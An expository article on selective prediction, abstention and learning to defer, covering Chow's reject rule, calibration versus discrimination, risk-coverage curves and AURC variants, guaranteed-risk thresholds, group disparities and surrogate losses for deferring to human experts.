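# Selective prediction, abstention and learning to defer as rewarded capabilities

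## The basic ideas of abstaining and handing a case over

Selective prediction lets a model decide, for each input, whether to answer. An ordinary classifier or language model returns an output every time, even when it is likely to be wrong. Pattern recognition engineers studied the idea in the 1950s under the name "reject option", and it has become more important with language models, which can produce a fluent answer whether or not they have the facts. In the related field of learning to defer, researchers train a model together with a rule for when an expert should decide instead.

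A model that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia can report a finding, abstain, or defer. When it abstains, it returns "no reading" without naming anyone to answer instead. Deferral passes the case to a particular decider, usually a human expert. Here, the model would send the scan to the radiologist on duty, who would make the diagnosis. The model gives no diagnosis in either case, but abstention and deferral need different scoring. A grader can score an abstention from the model's output alone, while the value of a deferral also depends on how well the radiologist reads that scan and what the radiologist's time costs.

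Escalation applies to agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. An agent escalates when it pauses mid-task to ask a person for information or a decision. For example, a coding agent told to delete old customer records might ask how old a record must be to qualify. Once the person replies, the agent continues the task, whereas a deferred X-ray does not come back to the model.

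### Safety refusals, unanswerable questions and gaps in knowledge

Some of the literature counts a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query. It considers whether the query is answerable, whether the model is confident in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. Failing any one of these tests outright is enough for the system to abstain. This is a sensible account of when a chatbot should hold back, but it combines the risk of a wrong answer with the risk of a harmful one, and these vary independently. A model may be certain of the nerve-agent recipe and should still refuse to give it. Teaching the model more chemistry should reduce the number of questions it skips for lack of knowledge, but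 should not change which ones it refuses as dangerous. Selective prediction deals with abstention in a narrower sense, which depends only on the chance that the answer would be wrong.

That chance can be high for two reasons. Some questions have no answer, because they rest on a false premise, leave out the context that would settle them, or ask for something nobody could know. Other questions have an answer, but the model lacks it. In an example of the second kind from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a widely used chatbot was asked for the title of the computer scientist Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which a librarian could find, and produced three different titles, all wrong. Some questions fall in between. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that three popular chatbots, asked only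 "What does PGGB stand for?", answered with a statistical term, an investment fund and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A careful human assistant would have admitted not knowing, or asked where the letters came from.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar but slightly different distinction for classifiers, between ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. In ambiguity rejection, the model abstains on inputs where it cannot recover the relation between input and label, either because the classes overlap or because the model is too simple for the pattern. In novelty rejection, it abstains on inputs unlike anything in the training data. More training data can make novel inputs familiar, but it cannot help the model distinguish two diseases that look identical on an X-ray.

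The reason a model abstains affects what should happen next. An expert can supply a fact that the model lacks, but if a question asks for the year of an event that never happened, handing it over only wastes someone's time because no expert can name the year.

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. L is the error penalty. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from giving it is

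p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining scores 0 for certain, so answering beats abstaining exactly when p(1 + L) > L, that is, when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. When p equals t, the two choices have the same expected score. The table applies the rule to four penalties and also shows the expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t = L/(1+L) | Expected score of answering at p = 0.8 | Better choice at p = 0.8 |
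|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | answer |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | abstain |

The row for L = 0 is ordinary accuracy. Any guess with some chance of being right then raises the expected score, even a stranger's birthday picked at random, which has a 1 in 365 chance. At L = 1 the same guess loses almost a full point on average. Kalai and colleagues, who use these four penalties, point out that rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors can create the same incentives. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining t, then, as before, answering is better than abstaining only when p exceeds t.

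This is an old result. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rejection rule for pattern recognition systems, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the approach back to work Chow published in 1957. Chow's rule is usually stated in terms of costs, with 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount c for a rejection. The expected cost of answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should answer when 1 − p < c, that is, when p > 1 − c. Subtracting each score from 1 and dividing by 1 + L converts points to these costs, giving 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c = 1/(1 + L) for an abstention. Chow's threshold 1 − c is therefore L/(1 + L), the same t as before.

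In Chow's version, a rejection cost of c = 0.2 corresponds to L = 4, and the classifier answers only when its probability of being correct is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the decision is the same whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so the model only needs to get the side of the threshold right, which is easier than estimating the probability exactly. With two possible labels, even a coin toss has an expected cost of only 0.5, so rejection is never worthwhile when c is above 0.5. In points, this means that abstaining on a yes-or-no test can raise the expected score only if L is above 1.

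A hospital may find it hard to weigh an unread scan against a missed pneumonia in the same units. It could instead cap the error rate and maximize the number of scans read, or fix the number of scans read and minimize errors. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both of these problems and Chow's lead to the same kind of strategy: make the best available prediction, and withhold it when its expected loss is above a threshold. The rule therefore has the same form whether or not anyone has agreed on a penalty, which only determines where the threshold goes.

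Chow's cost c is the same for every case, which suits abstention better than deferral. A radiologist may be far better than the model at reading faint shadows but no better at reading blurred films, so a deferral rule has to compare the radiologist with the model on each case.

### Coverage and selective risk

Write h(x) for the model's answer to case x, y for the right answer, g(x) for the model's confidence, and τ for the level of confidence below which it abstains. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself:

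coverage = P(g(x) ≥ τ).

Selective risk is the error rate among the cases it answers:

selective risk = P(h(x) ≠ y | g(x) ≥ τ).

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form of selective risk, in which any loss can replace the count of errors. Raising the confidence threshold τ lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage as τ varies gives the risk–coverage curve.

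A language model that writes "I don't know" has no visible τ, but we can still calculate its coverage and selective risk from its output. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. Its coverage was therefore 48% and its selective risk was 26/48, or about 54%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, so its coverage was 99% and its selective risk was higher, at about 76%.

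### Why calibration is not enough

The rule compares p with t, but nobody observes p. What a system has is a confidence score, and the rule works as derived only if that score can stand in for the probability of being right. A model has this property, calibration, when

P(answer is right | g(x) = p) = p for every p.

Calibration is usually compared to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Poor calibration can lower a model's score. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0. A model that reports 0.9 confidence on answers that are right only 60% of the time will give those answers and lose 0.6 points on each, on average.

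A calibrated model can be almost useless for selective prediction. Imagine a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) shows formally that a constant score of this kind has a calibration error of exactly zero. Under a penalty of 1, the model answers everything and scores 60 − 40 = 20. Under a penalty of 3, the threshold is 0.75, so it answers nothing and scores 0. A second model with the same 60 right answers, but with confidence near 1 on those and near 0 on the rest, scores 60 under either penalty. The first model lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

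Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it was below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. Yona and colleagues take 0.70 to 0.85 from the literature as the typical range for factual questions, but that range rests partly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini, which are old models by now. A newer model could do better, but only by separating right answers from wrong ones more sharply, since better calibration alone would not help.

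How well a model appears to judge its own answers also depends a good deal on how its confidence is extracted. Matta and colleagues tested one open-weight reasoning model from the Qwen family on 1,500 SimpleQA questions. Asking it to state the probability that its answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.559, barely above chance. Sampling 16 answers to each question and measuring how often they agreed gave 0.825. Calibration alone is not enough to choose a method, because *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

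Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. Given enough cases with known answers, an engineer can learn that cases scored 0.9 are right only about 60% of the time and relabel them 0.6. If the relabelling keeps the scores in the same order, the model's most confident half of cases stays the same, and so does its error rate. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) make this point in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* about standard recalibration methods, which rescale confidence scores but rarely reorder them. Closing the gap to an ideal selective classifier requires scores that rank the cases differently.

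Even a corrected score is an estimate, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. Calibration also holds only for a particular mix of cases, so an X-ray model that is calibrated across a whole hospital can be badly overconfident on children's scans.

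### Rewarded capabilities, and two roles for a system

A model can be good at knowing when to abstain even if nobody has a reason to develop that skill. Under plain accuracy, the threshold for answering is 0 and the skill earns no points. A capability is rewarded if it raises a score that developers train on, use to select models, or advertise. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores shape the choice of data, architectures and algorithms throughout development, so skills that no score measures tend to lose out to skills that are scored. Among other remedies, they propose open rubrics, which tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer along with the question. Advertising is the weakest of the three kinds of reward, but OpenAI's announcement provides an example. It listed the abstention rates of its two models beside their accuracy and presented the newer model's fewer errors as the better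 result.

It is less clear what developers would build if deferral counted in this way, because the same skill serves two different uses. In an assistive role, a person makes every decision with the system's support, as when a radiologist reads every scan alongside the model's opinion. In an autonomous role, the system's output takes effect without a person deciding the case, as when the model's report goes straight into the patient's record. Deferral helps the radiologist who reads every scan by showing which of the model's opinions to distrust. But a system that defers 30% of scans may be handling the other 70% without a radiologist.

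Some technical papers tend to favour the autonomous use without arguing for it. Hendrickx and colleagues say one benefit of a reject option is that people need to step in for only a small number of cases. The version of the problem with a capped error rate goes further, because its stated objective is to maximise coverage. If a hospital ran its X-ray model that way, every improvement in the model's ability to identify its own mistakes would mean more scans that no radiologist decides. A hospital that kept a radiologist on every scan could instead use the improvement to direct attention to the doubtful ones. We therefore need to examine whether the evidence suggests that scoring well-judged deferral would push AI systems toward assisting people or toward automating more of their work.

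## Risk–coverage curves and what they measure

### Building the curve

A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate on the predictions a model keeps (selective risk) against the fraction it keeps (coverage). To draw one, we sort the model's predictions on a test set from most to least confident, then compute the error rate for the top prediction, the top two, and so on until every prediction is included. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average of these error rates.

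Suppose a model makes five predictions and gets two wrong. If the wrong answers are its least confident, the error rates as coverage grows from one answer to five are 0, 0, 0, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC, their average, is 0.13. If the wrong answers rank third and fifth in confidence, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and AURC is 0.20. If the wrong answers are its most confident, the rates are 1, 1, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, and AURC is 0.71. Accuracy is 60% in all three cases. Ranking the answers at random would give an AURC of 0.40 on average, so in the third case a random ranking would usually be better than the model's confidence.

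Any score that ranks the cases can serve as the confidence score. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) drew risk–coverage curves for six language models on scientific claims and biomedical questions. Their system broke each claim or question into conditions, and a separate model checked those conditions against the evidence. The strength of the evidence for or against the conditions was the confidence score. Accuracy differed only modestly between the six models, while withholding the least confident answers cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage.

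### Picking a point on the curve

Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener formalized the setting for the curve in 2010, treating a selective classifier as a pair of functions, one that makes a prediction and one that decides whether to release it. They also studied an extreme version, perfect selective classification, in which the algorithm may answer only when its answer is guaranteed to be correct. As *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) describes it, the algorithm starts with a set of candidate rules, discards any that misclassify a training example, and answers only where all the remaining rules agree.

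Suppose patients count as feverish above some unknown temperature, and the training data include a patient without fever at 37.4°C and one with fever at 38.1°C. Every cut-off between those two temperatures fits the data. All of them give the same answer for a patient at 39°C, so the algorithm answers. They disagree about a patient at 37.8°C, so it abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener found that no method that never errs can cover more cases. But the guarantee holds only if one of the candidate rules is exactly right and the training labels contain no mistakes, which is rare in practice.

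Most systems therefore have to accept some errors, and someone has to choose how many. The bounded-risk formulation caps selective risk and maximises coverage, while the bounded-coverage formulation sets a minimum coverage and minimises risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models, respectively. *SelectiveNet* (2019) uses the bounded-coverage formulation and notes that a model built for a chosen coverage can be converted into one that controls risk.

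Both lead to a confidence threshold, as Chow's rule does, but a cap on the average error rate can allow a model to answer cases whose individual risk of error is well above the cap. Suppose that a model has a 1% chance of misreading each of 80 scans and a 15% chance of misreading each of another 20. The expected number of errors is 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 in 100, so under a 5% cap the model reads them all. Chow's rule with a rejection cost of 0.05 applies to each scan separately, so the model abstains on the 20 riskier ones. Franc and colleagues derive a general solution in which the highest risk accepted for a single case is never below the target for the average, because safer cases bring the average down.

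### A guaranteed error rate

A threshold that gave a 1% error rate on past cases might owe some of that to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allow for this with a procedure called selection with guaranteed risk, or SGR. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, a labelled sample, a target error rate r\*, and a small probability δ of the guarantee failing. SGR then looks for a threshold such that

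P(selective risk > r\*) < δ,

where the probability is over the random draw of the labelled sample.

SGR tries a threshold, counts the errors among the cases above it, and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. For example, 5 errors in 1,000 accepted cases is an observed rate of 0.5%, but the upper bound at 99.9% confidence is about 1.6%. If the bound is below the target, SGR lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each step halves the range left to search, so a sample of 5,000 needs 13 thresholds. SGR divides δ by the number of thresholds so that the chance of any bound failing stays below δ.

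Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 and tested SGR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using a network with about 93.5% accuracy. With a target error rate of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of the held-out images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and got 4.86% of those wrong. On the harder ImageNet collection, they reported a guaranteed error rate of 2% at almost 60% coverage, counting an answer as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses.

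The guarantee applies to the average over accepted cases, so it does not limit the risk for any particular patient or type of patient. It also holds only for a single target chosen in advance, as *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out. A hospital that tried ten targets and kept the most attractive result would need a smaller δ for each.

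A more serious problem is that the proof assumes the labelled sample and all later cases are drawn independently from the same distribution. If a hospital sets the threshold using scans from one machine and then buys another, the guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in SGR detects the change. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers, though not SGR itself, on photographs with increasingly severe corruption and on cancer images from a different hospital system. As the shift grew stronger, the results fell further below the ideal curve and the models made more high-confidence errors, which a fixed threshold lets through.

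### Problems with AURC and proposed repairs

AURC depends both on how often a model is right and on how well it ranks its answers. On a large test set, a model with a 40% error rate and a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.09, which is about the same as that of a model with a 9% error rate that ranks its answers at random.

AURC takes accuracy into account, which makes it useful for choosing between whole systems. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019) took an image classifier with 95.3% accuracy on 10,000 predictions and changed its 300 least confident right answers into wrong ones. This made the classifier worse, but its AUROC, which ignores accuracy, rose from 93.7% to 98.1% because the new errors were easy to spot. Its AURC correctly got worse, by more than a third.

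A researcher comparing confidence scores needs to take accuracy out. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) introduced excess AURC, which subtracts the area under the ideal curve, where every wrong answer ranks below every right one. For a model with overall error rate r, that area is approximately

r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

Excess AURC still depends partly on the model's accuracy, so *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) divides it by the difference between the areas for random and ideal ranking. The resulting normalised AURC is 0 for an ideal ranking and 1 for a random one.

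Neither repair changes how AURC averages over coverages. Franc and colleagues show that AURC is the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked uniformly at random. A hospital that wants its model to read 80% of scans has little interest in the error rate among the most confident 2%, but mistakes there have a large effect on AURC. With five predictions, an error on the most confident one raises the error rate at all five coverage levels and adds 0.46 to AURC, while an error on the least confident adds 0.04. In the large-sample formula from Zhou and colleagues, an error has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with lower confidence. The weight is 0.7 for a case in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile.

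*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) replaces selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all cases instead of only the accepted ones. This equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, is the average risk that a case is both wrong and accepted. Each pair of answers ranked in the wrong order now adds the same amount to AUGRC, wherever it occurs in the ranking. The table compares the scores for five predictions, two of them wrong.

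| Ranks of the two errors | AURC | Excess AURC | Normalised AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 1.36 | 0.24 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 2.16 | 0.36 |

When the errors rank second and fourth, or first and fifth, three of the six right–wrong pairs are in the wrong order, which is no better than chance. AUGRC is the same for both orderings, but normalised AURC is better than random for the first and worse than random for the second. Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the scores' rankings on five of them. AUGRC still combines accuracy with ranking quality, which they consider right for a benchmark, and averages over every coverage.

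A hospital that has already agreed on an acceptable error rate can skip the area under the curve and plan with the coverage at that target risk. This coverage doesn't show how the model performs at other targets, and its estimate can depend on very few errors when the target is strict.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the usual estimate of AURC is biased, which is a separate problem for small test sets. The model with a 40% error rate and a perfect ranking has a true AURC of 0.09, but its estimated AURC averages 0.17 over all possible test sets of five cases. The estimate approaches the true value as the test set grows, so comparing AURCs from test sets of very different sizes is risky.

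### Two applied studies from 2026

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) covers mass spectrometry, in which chemists break up an unknown molecule and try to identify it from the masses of the fragments. The paper's model predicts chemical substructures and uses them to rank up to 256 candidate molecules. The main version ranked the right molecule first for 13% of test spectra and in the top 20 for 48%.

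In a comparison of many confidence scores for a model that ranks candidate molecules, a score that measured uncertainty about the ranking had a normalised AURC of 0.35 for the top-ranked candidate. A score that measured uncertainty about the substructures had a normalised AURC of 0.92, close to random. The model could be sure of the substructures and still pick the wrong molecule if several candidates shared them. A confidence score therefore needs to measure uncertainty about the answer that the user will act on.

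They then ran SGR with δ = 0.001. For the top-20 list and a target error rate of 50%, it accepted up to 87% of spectra, but that target was only slightly below the error rate without abstention, which was about 52%. For the single top candidate, where the model was wrong 87% of the time, SGR could guarantee the targets only on a small part of the data. Error rates on held-out spectra stayed below the target throughout. However, every candidate list in the benchmark included the true molecule, which a chemist with an unknown sample cannot assume.

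*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) compares a single image model with an ensemble that averages its output with a second model's. Both labeled 917 images of cervical cells as normal or abnormal. Accuracy was 96.6% for the single model and 97.3% for the ensemble, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the ensemble halved AURC, from 0.0045 to 0.0022, and did better in all five rounds of cross-validation. On the pooled test predictions, the ensemble could answer 72.8% of cases before making its first error, compared with 18.3% for the single model.

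The AURC result is more convincing than the zero-error result, since one confident mistake among 917 images determined the 18.3% figure. The ensemble was also less well calibrated and missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single model. In screening, missing an abnormality is worse than raising a false alarm, but AURC weights the two errors equally. The dataset also has almost three abnormal cells for every normal one, whereas most slides in a real screening programme are normal.

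### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

On the ideal curve, a model with 80% accuracy makes no errors until coverage passes 80%. Rabanser and Papernot split the shortfall from this ideal into five sources. Some cases are inherently ambiguous, so even the best possible model would get some wrong. The model may be too simple for the task. Its confidence score may rank cases in the wrong order. The test set may be too small to measure the curve precisely. The last source combines imperfect training with changes in the data after training.

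No confidence score can fix inherent ambiguity, because it cannot rank cases that are all equally doubtful. In the experiments, the curve was worse for images whose labels people disagreed about, and larger networks came closer to the ideal than smaller ones.

Ranking errors are easier to reduce, but standard recalibration left the shortfall almost unchanged on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it the most, which fits the Pap smear result. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest testing for ranking errors by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved. The method cannot assign each part of the shortfall to a single cause because the five sources overlap. For example, a larger network usually improves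 both accuracy and ranking.

### Error gaps between groups

A risk–coverage curve can improve on average while getting worse for some groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five datasets in which models tend to rely on misleading cues. One is a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with fluid around the lungs also have a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet.

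Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On a set of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour, however, accuracy fell for the group on which the model was already least accurate. On MultiNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20.

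Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Abstaining removes the cases with margins near zero and keeps both extremes. Suppose the margins in one group follow a bell curve centred one standard deviation above zero. The model is right on 84% of this group, and abstaining on everything within one standard deviation of zero raises its accuracy on the rest to 96%. If another group's curve is centred a quarter of a standard deviation below zero, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because most of the confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, accuracy rises steadily with abstention if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below.

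To fix this, they trained the model to minimise its loss on the worst group instead of its average loss. Abstention then helped the worst group on every dataset, although small gaps remained on two. This method needs group labels for the training data, which developers often lack.

Later work supports the warning but also finds a use for abstention in fairness. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes the problem to uncertainty being concentrated in under-represented groups. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstaining lowered the error rate but unpredictably improved or worsened the balance of predictions between demographic groups, much as abstaining at random did. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), however, cites a 2021 proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that a classifier forced to decide every case cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria, so abstention is sometimes necessary.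 It also warns that confidence-based abstention falls unevenly on small subgroups, and that most fairness checks cover only broad groups.

A model could be equally accurate across groups on the cases it accepts and still be unfair, because it could abstain on most members of one group. Whether abstaining harms them depends on what happens to them next.

### The cases the model does not answer

Selective risk leaves out every case on which the model abstains, and generalised risk counts those cases as free of error, so neither measures what happens after the model abstains. Ding and colleagues note that each low-confidence case then needs something expensive, such as a larger model, an expert's examination or a more cautious decision. Coverage reflects how many such cases there are, but it treats a case that takes two minutes to check the same as one that waits two weeks.

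In the Pap smear results, the ensemble at 72.8% coverage leaves about 250 of the 917 images to a cytologist, including all 25 that it would have got wrong. It would therefore have been right on about 90% of the images it handed over. Compared with using the ensemble alone, a cytologist who reads those difficult cells with 95% accuracy would halve the number of errors and one who reads them with 80% accuracy would double it, but the risk–coverage curve would be the same in both cases.

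## Training a model to choose between itself and an expert

A fixed rejection cost doesn't account for how well the expert would do on each case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) posed the problem of learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly* to address this. They imagine a model that detects melanoma but is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. With a fixed rejection cost, the model would pass these cases to a doctor, even if the doctor were worse at recognising them and the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

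### The loss for the whole system

Let h(x) be the model's answer to case x, m the expert's answer and y the right answer. Consulting the expert costs c, measured in the same units as an error. The system loss on one case is

1[h(x) ≠ y] if the model answers,

1[m ≠ y] + c if the expert decides,

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The aim of training is to make the average of this loss as small as possible.

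The best deferral rule follows directly. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's answer is right and q(x) the probability that the expert's is, both given what the model can see. Answering has an expected loss of 1 − p(x), and deferring has an expected loss of 1 − q(x) + c. The model should therefore defer when

q(x) − c > p(x).

The expert may have information the model lacks, such as the patient's history, and q(x) averages over that information. If the expert is never wrong, q(x) is 1 and this becomes Chow's rule. Madras and colleagues show more generally that a fixed rejection cost is the special case in which the expert's expected loss is the same on every input.

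The table applies the rule to three chest X-rays with a consultation cost of 0.05.

| Scan | Model right (p) | Expert right (q) | Loss if model answers | Loss if expert decides | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear film | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.06 | model |
| Faint shadow | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.13 | expert |
| Blurred film | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | model |

The expert is slightly better on the clear film, but not by enough to offset the penalty for asking. The model is least sure about the blurred film but should still answer, because the expert is worse on it. A model that deferred whenever its confidence was below 0.8 would hand over both difficult films, raising the total expected loss on the three scans from 0.56 to 0.66.

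Madras and colleagues tested the idea by predicting reoffending from records of criminal defendants, with a second classifier simulating a judge. They gave the simulated judge information that the model lacked, then flipped its decisions about younger defendants 30% of the time, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two was still more accurate than either alone. The model learned to defer more often on older defendants, where the simulated judge was reliable, and at any given deferral rate it did better than a model trained with a fixed penalty for rejecting a case. The result supports the method, but the experiment did not test whether real judges have strengths and weaknesses that a model could learn.

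### Why the system loss is hard to minimise

Neural networks learn by small adjustments to their weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The system loss counts errors, so it falls only when an answer changes from wrong to right. Most small adjustments leave it unchanged, which gives training no direction to follow.

Even without flat spots in the loss, finding a good classifier and deferral rule can be computationally hard. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, considered yes-or-no questions where the classifier and the deferral rule are both linear, so each divides the cases with a single flat boundary. They proved that even if some pair of boundaries gives no errors, no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Without deferral, finding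 an error-free linear boundary is easy when one exists. They also wrote an exact solver for the linear problem, but it only works on moderately sized datasets.

An obvious way around this is to train two models separately, one to do the task and the other to predict when the expert will be right. The system defers if the expert is more likely to be right than the first model, according to the two models' confidence estimates. Raghu and colleagues proposed this in 2019. With unlimited data and sufficiently flexible models, it produces the optimal rule.

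A classifier trained on its own doesn't learn to make up for what the expert does badly. Suppose that 80 of every 100 scans are of adults and 20 are of children, and that a small model can learn to read one group perfectly but not both. The radiologist is perfect on adults and no better than chance on children. A model trained on its own would learn to read the adult scans, because there are more of them, and the system would get about 90 scans right. If the model instead learned to read the children's scans and left the adults' to the radiologist, the system would get all 100 right. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses a similar example to argue for training the classifier and the deferral rule together.

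### An extra class for deferring

Mozannar and Sontag replaced the system loss with a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that training can minimise. For a task with K possible labels, they gave the network K + 1 outputs, one for each label and one for "defer". The network converts its raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Let s(y) be the share of the right label and s(defer) the share of the extra class. The surrogate loss is

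−log s(y) − 1[m = y] log s(defer).

The term −log s(y) is the ordinary training loss for a classifier, which falls as the right label's share rises. The other term rewards deferring, but only on cases where the expert was right. When the expert was wrong, that term is zero, and the network can lower its loss only by raising the right label's share. Once trained, the network outputs the label with the largest share, or defers if the extra class has the largest.

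To see why this works, suppose many cases look the same to the model and the expert is right on a fraction q of them. The extra class then receives total credit q, while the labels receive total credit 1, divided according to how often each is right. The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to the credit, which gives the most likely label p/(1 + q) and the extra class q/(1 + q). The extra class therefore has the larger share exactly when q > p, which is the optimal rule when there is no consultation cost. For the faint shadow, the shares are 0.36 for the more likely label, 0.16 for the other and 0.48 for deferring. A more general version of the loss can include a consultation cost, because it credits each option by how far its cost is below that of the worst option.

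A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is consistent, the first such result for deferral with more than two labels. However, the definition assumes that the model can represent any function, which is not true of a real network.

### Problems with the first loss, and their repairs

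Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found that this method can produce estimates above 1 for the expert's chance of being right. Since the extra class should have a share of q/(1 + q), we can estimate q, the expert's chance of being right, as s(defer)/(1 − s(defer)). This estimate is above 1 whenever the share is above one half. In their test on CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five, this happened on 39.4% of the test images.

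Verma and Nalisnick's repair, a one-versus-all loss, treats the problem as K + 1 yes-or-no questions, one for whether each of the K labels is right and one for whether the expert is. Each answer has its own probability between 0 and 1. After they capped the original loss's impossible values at 1, its estimates of the expert's accuracy were off by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 3.0 for the one-versus-all loss. The new loss is also consistent. One drawback is that the probabilities of the labels no longer have to add up to 1.

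A network can defer on the right cases even when its estimate of q is an impossible value, because the decision depends only on which share is largest. But a hospital would need an accurate estimate to tell its radiologists how reliable they were likely to be on a case, or to change the consultation cost after training.

Another problem appears when the model is too simple to represent the optimal rule. Mozannar and Sontag saw signs of this in 200 randomly generated problems with linear models. Their consistent loss did no better than comparing the confidences of two separately trained models. A variant that ignored the label whenever the expert was right did 6.4 points better, though it is not guaranteed to be consistent.

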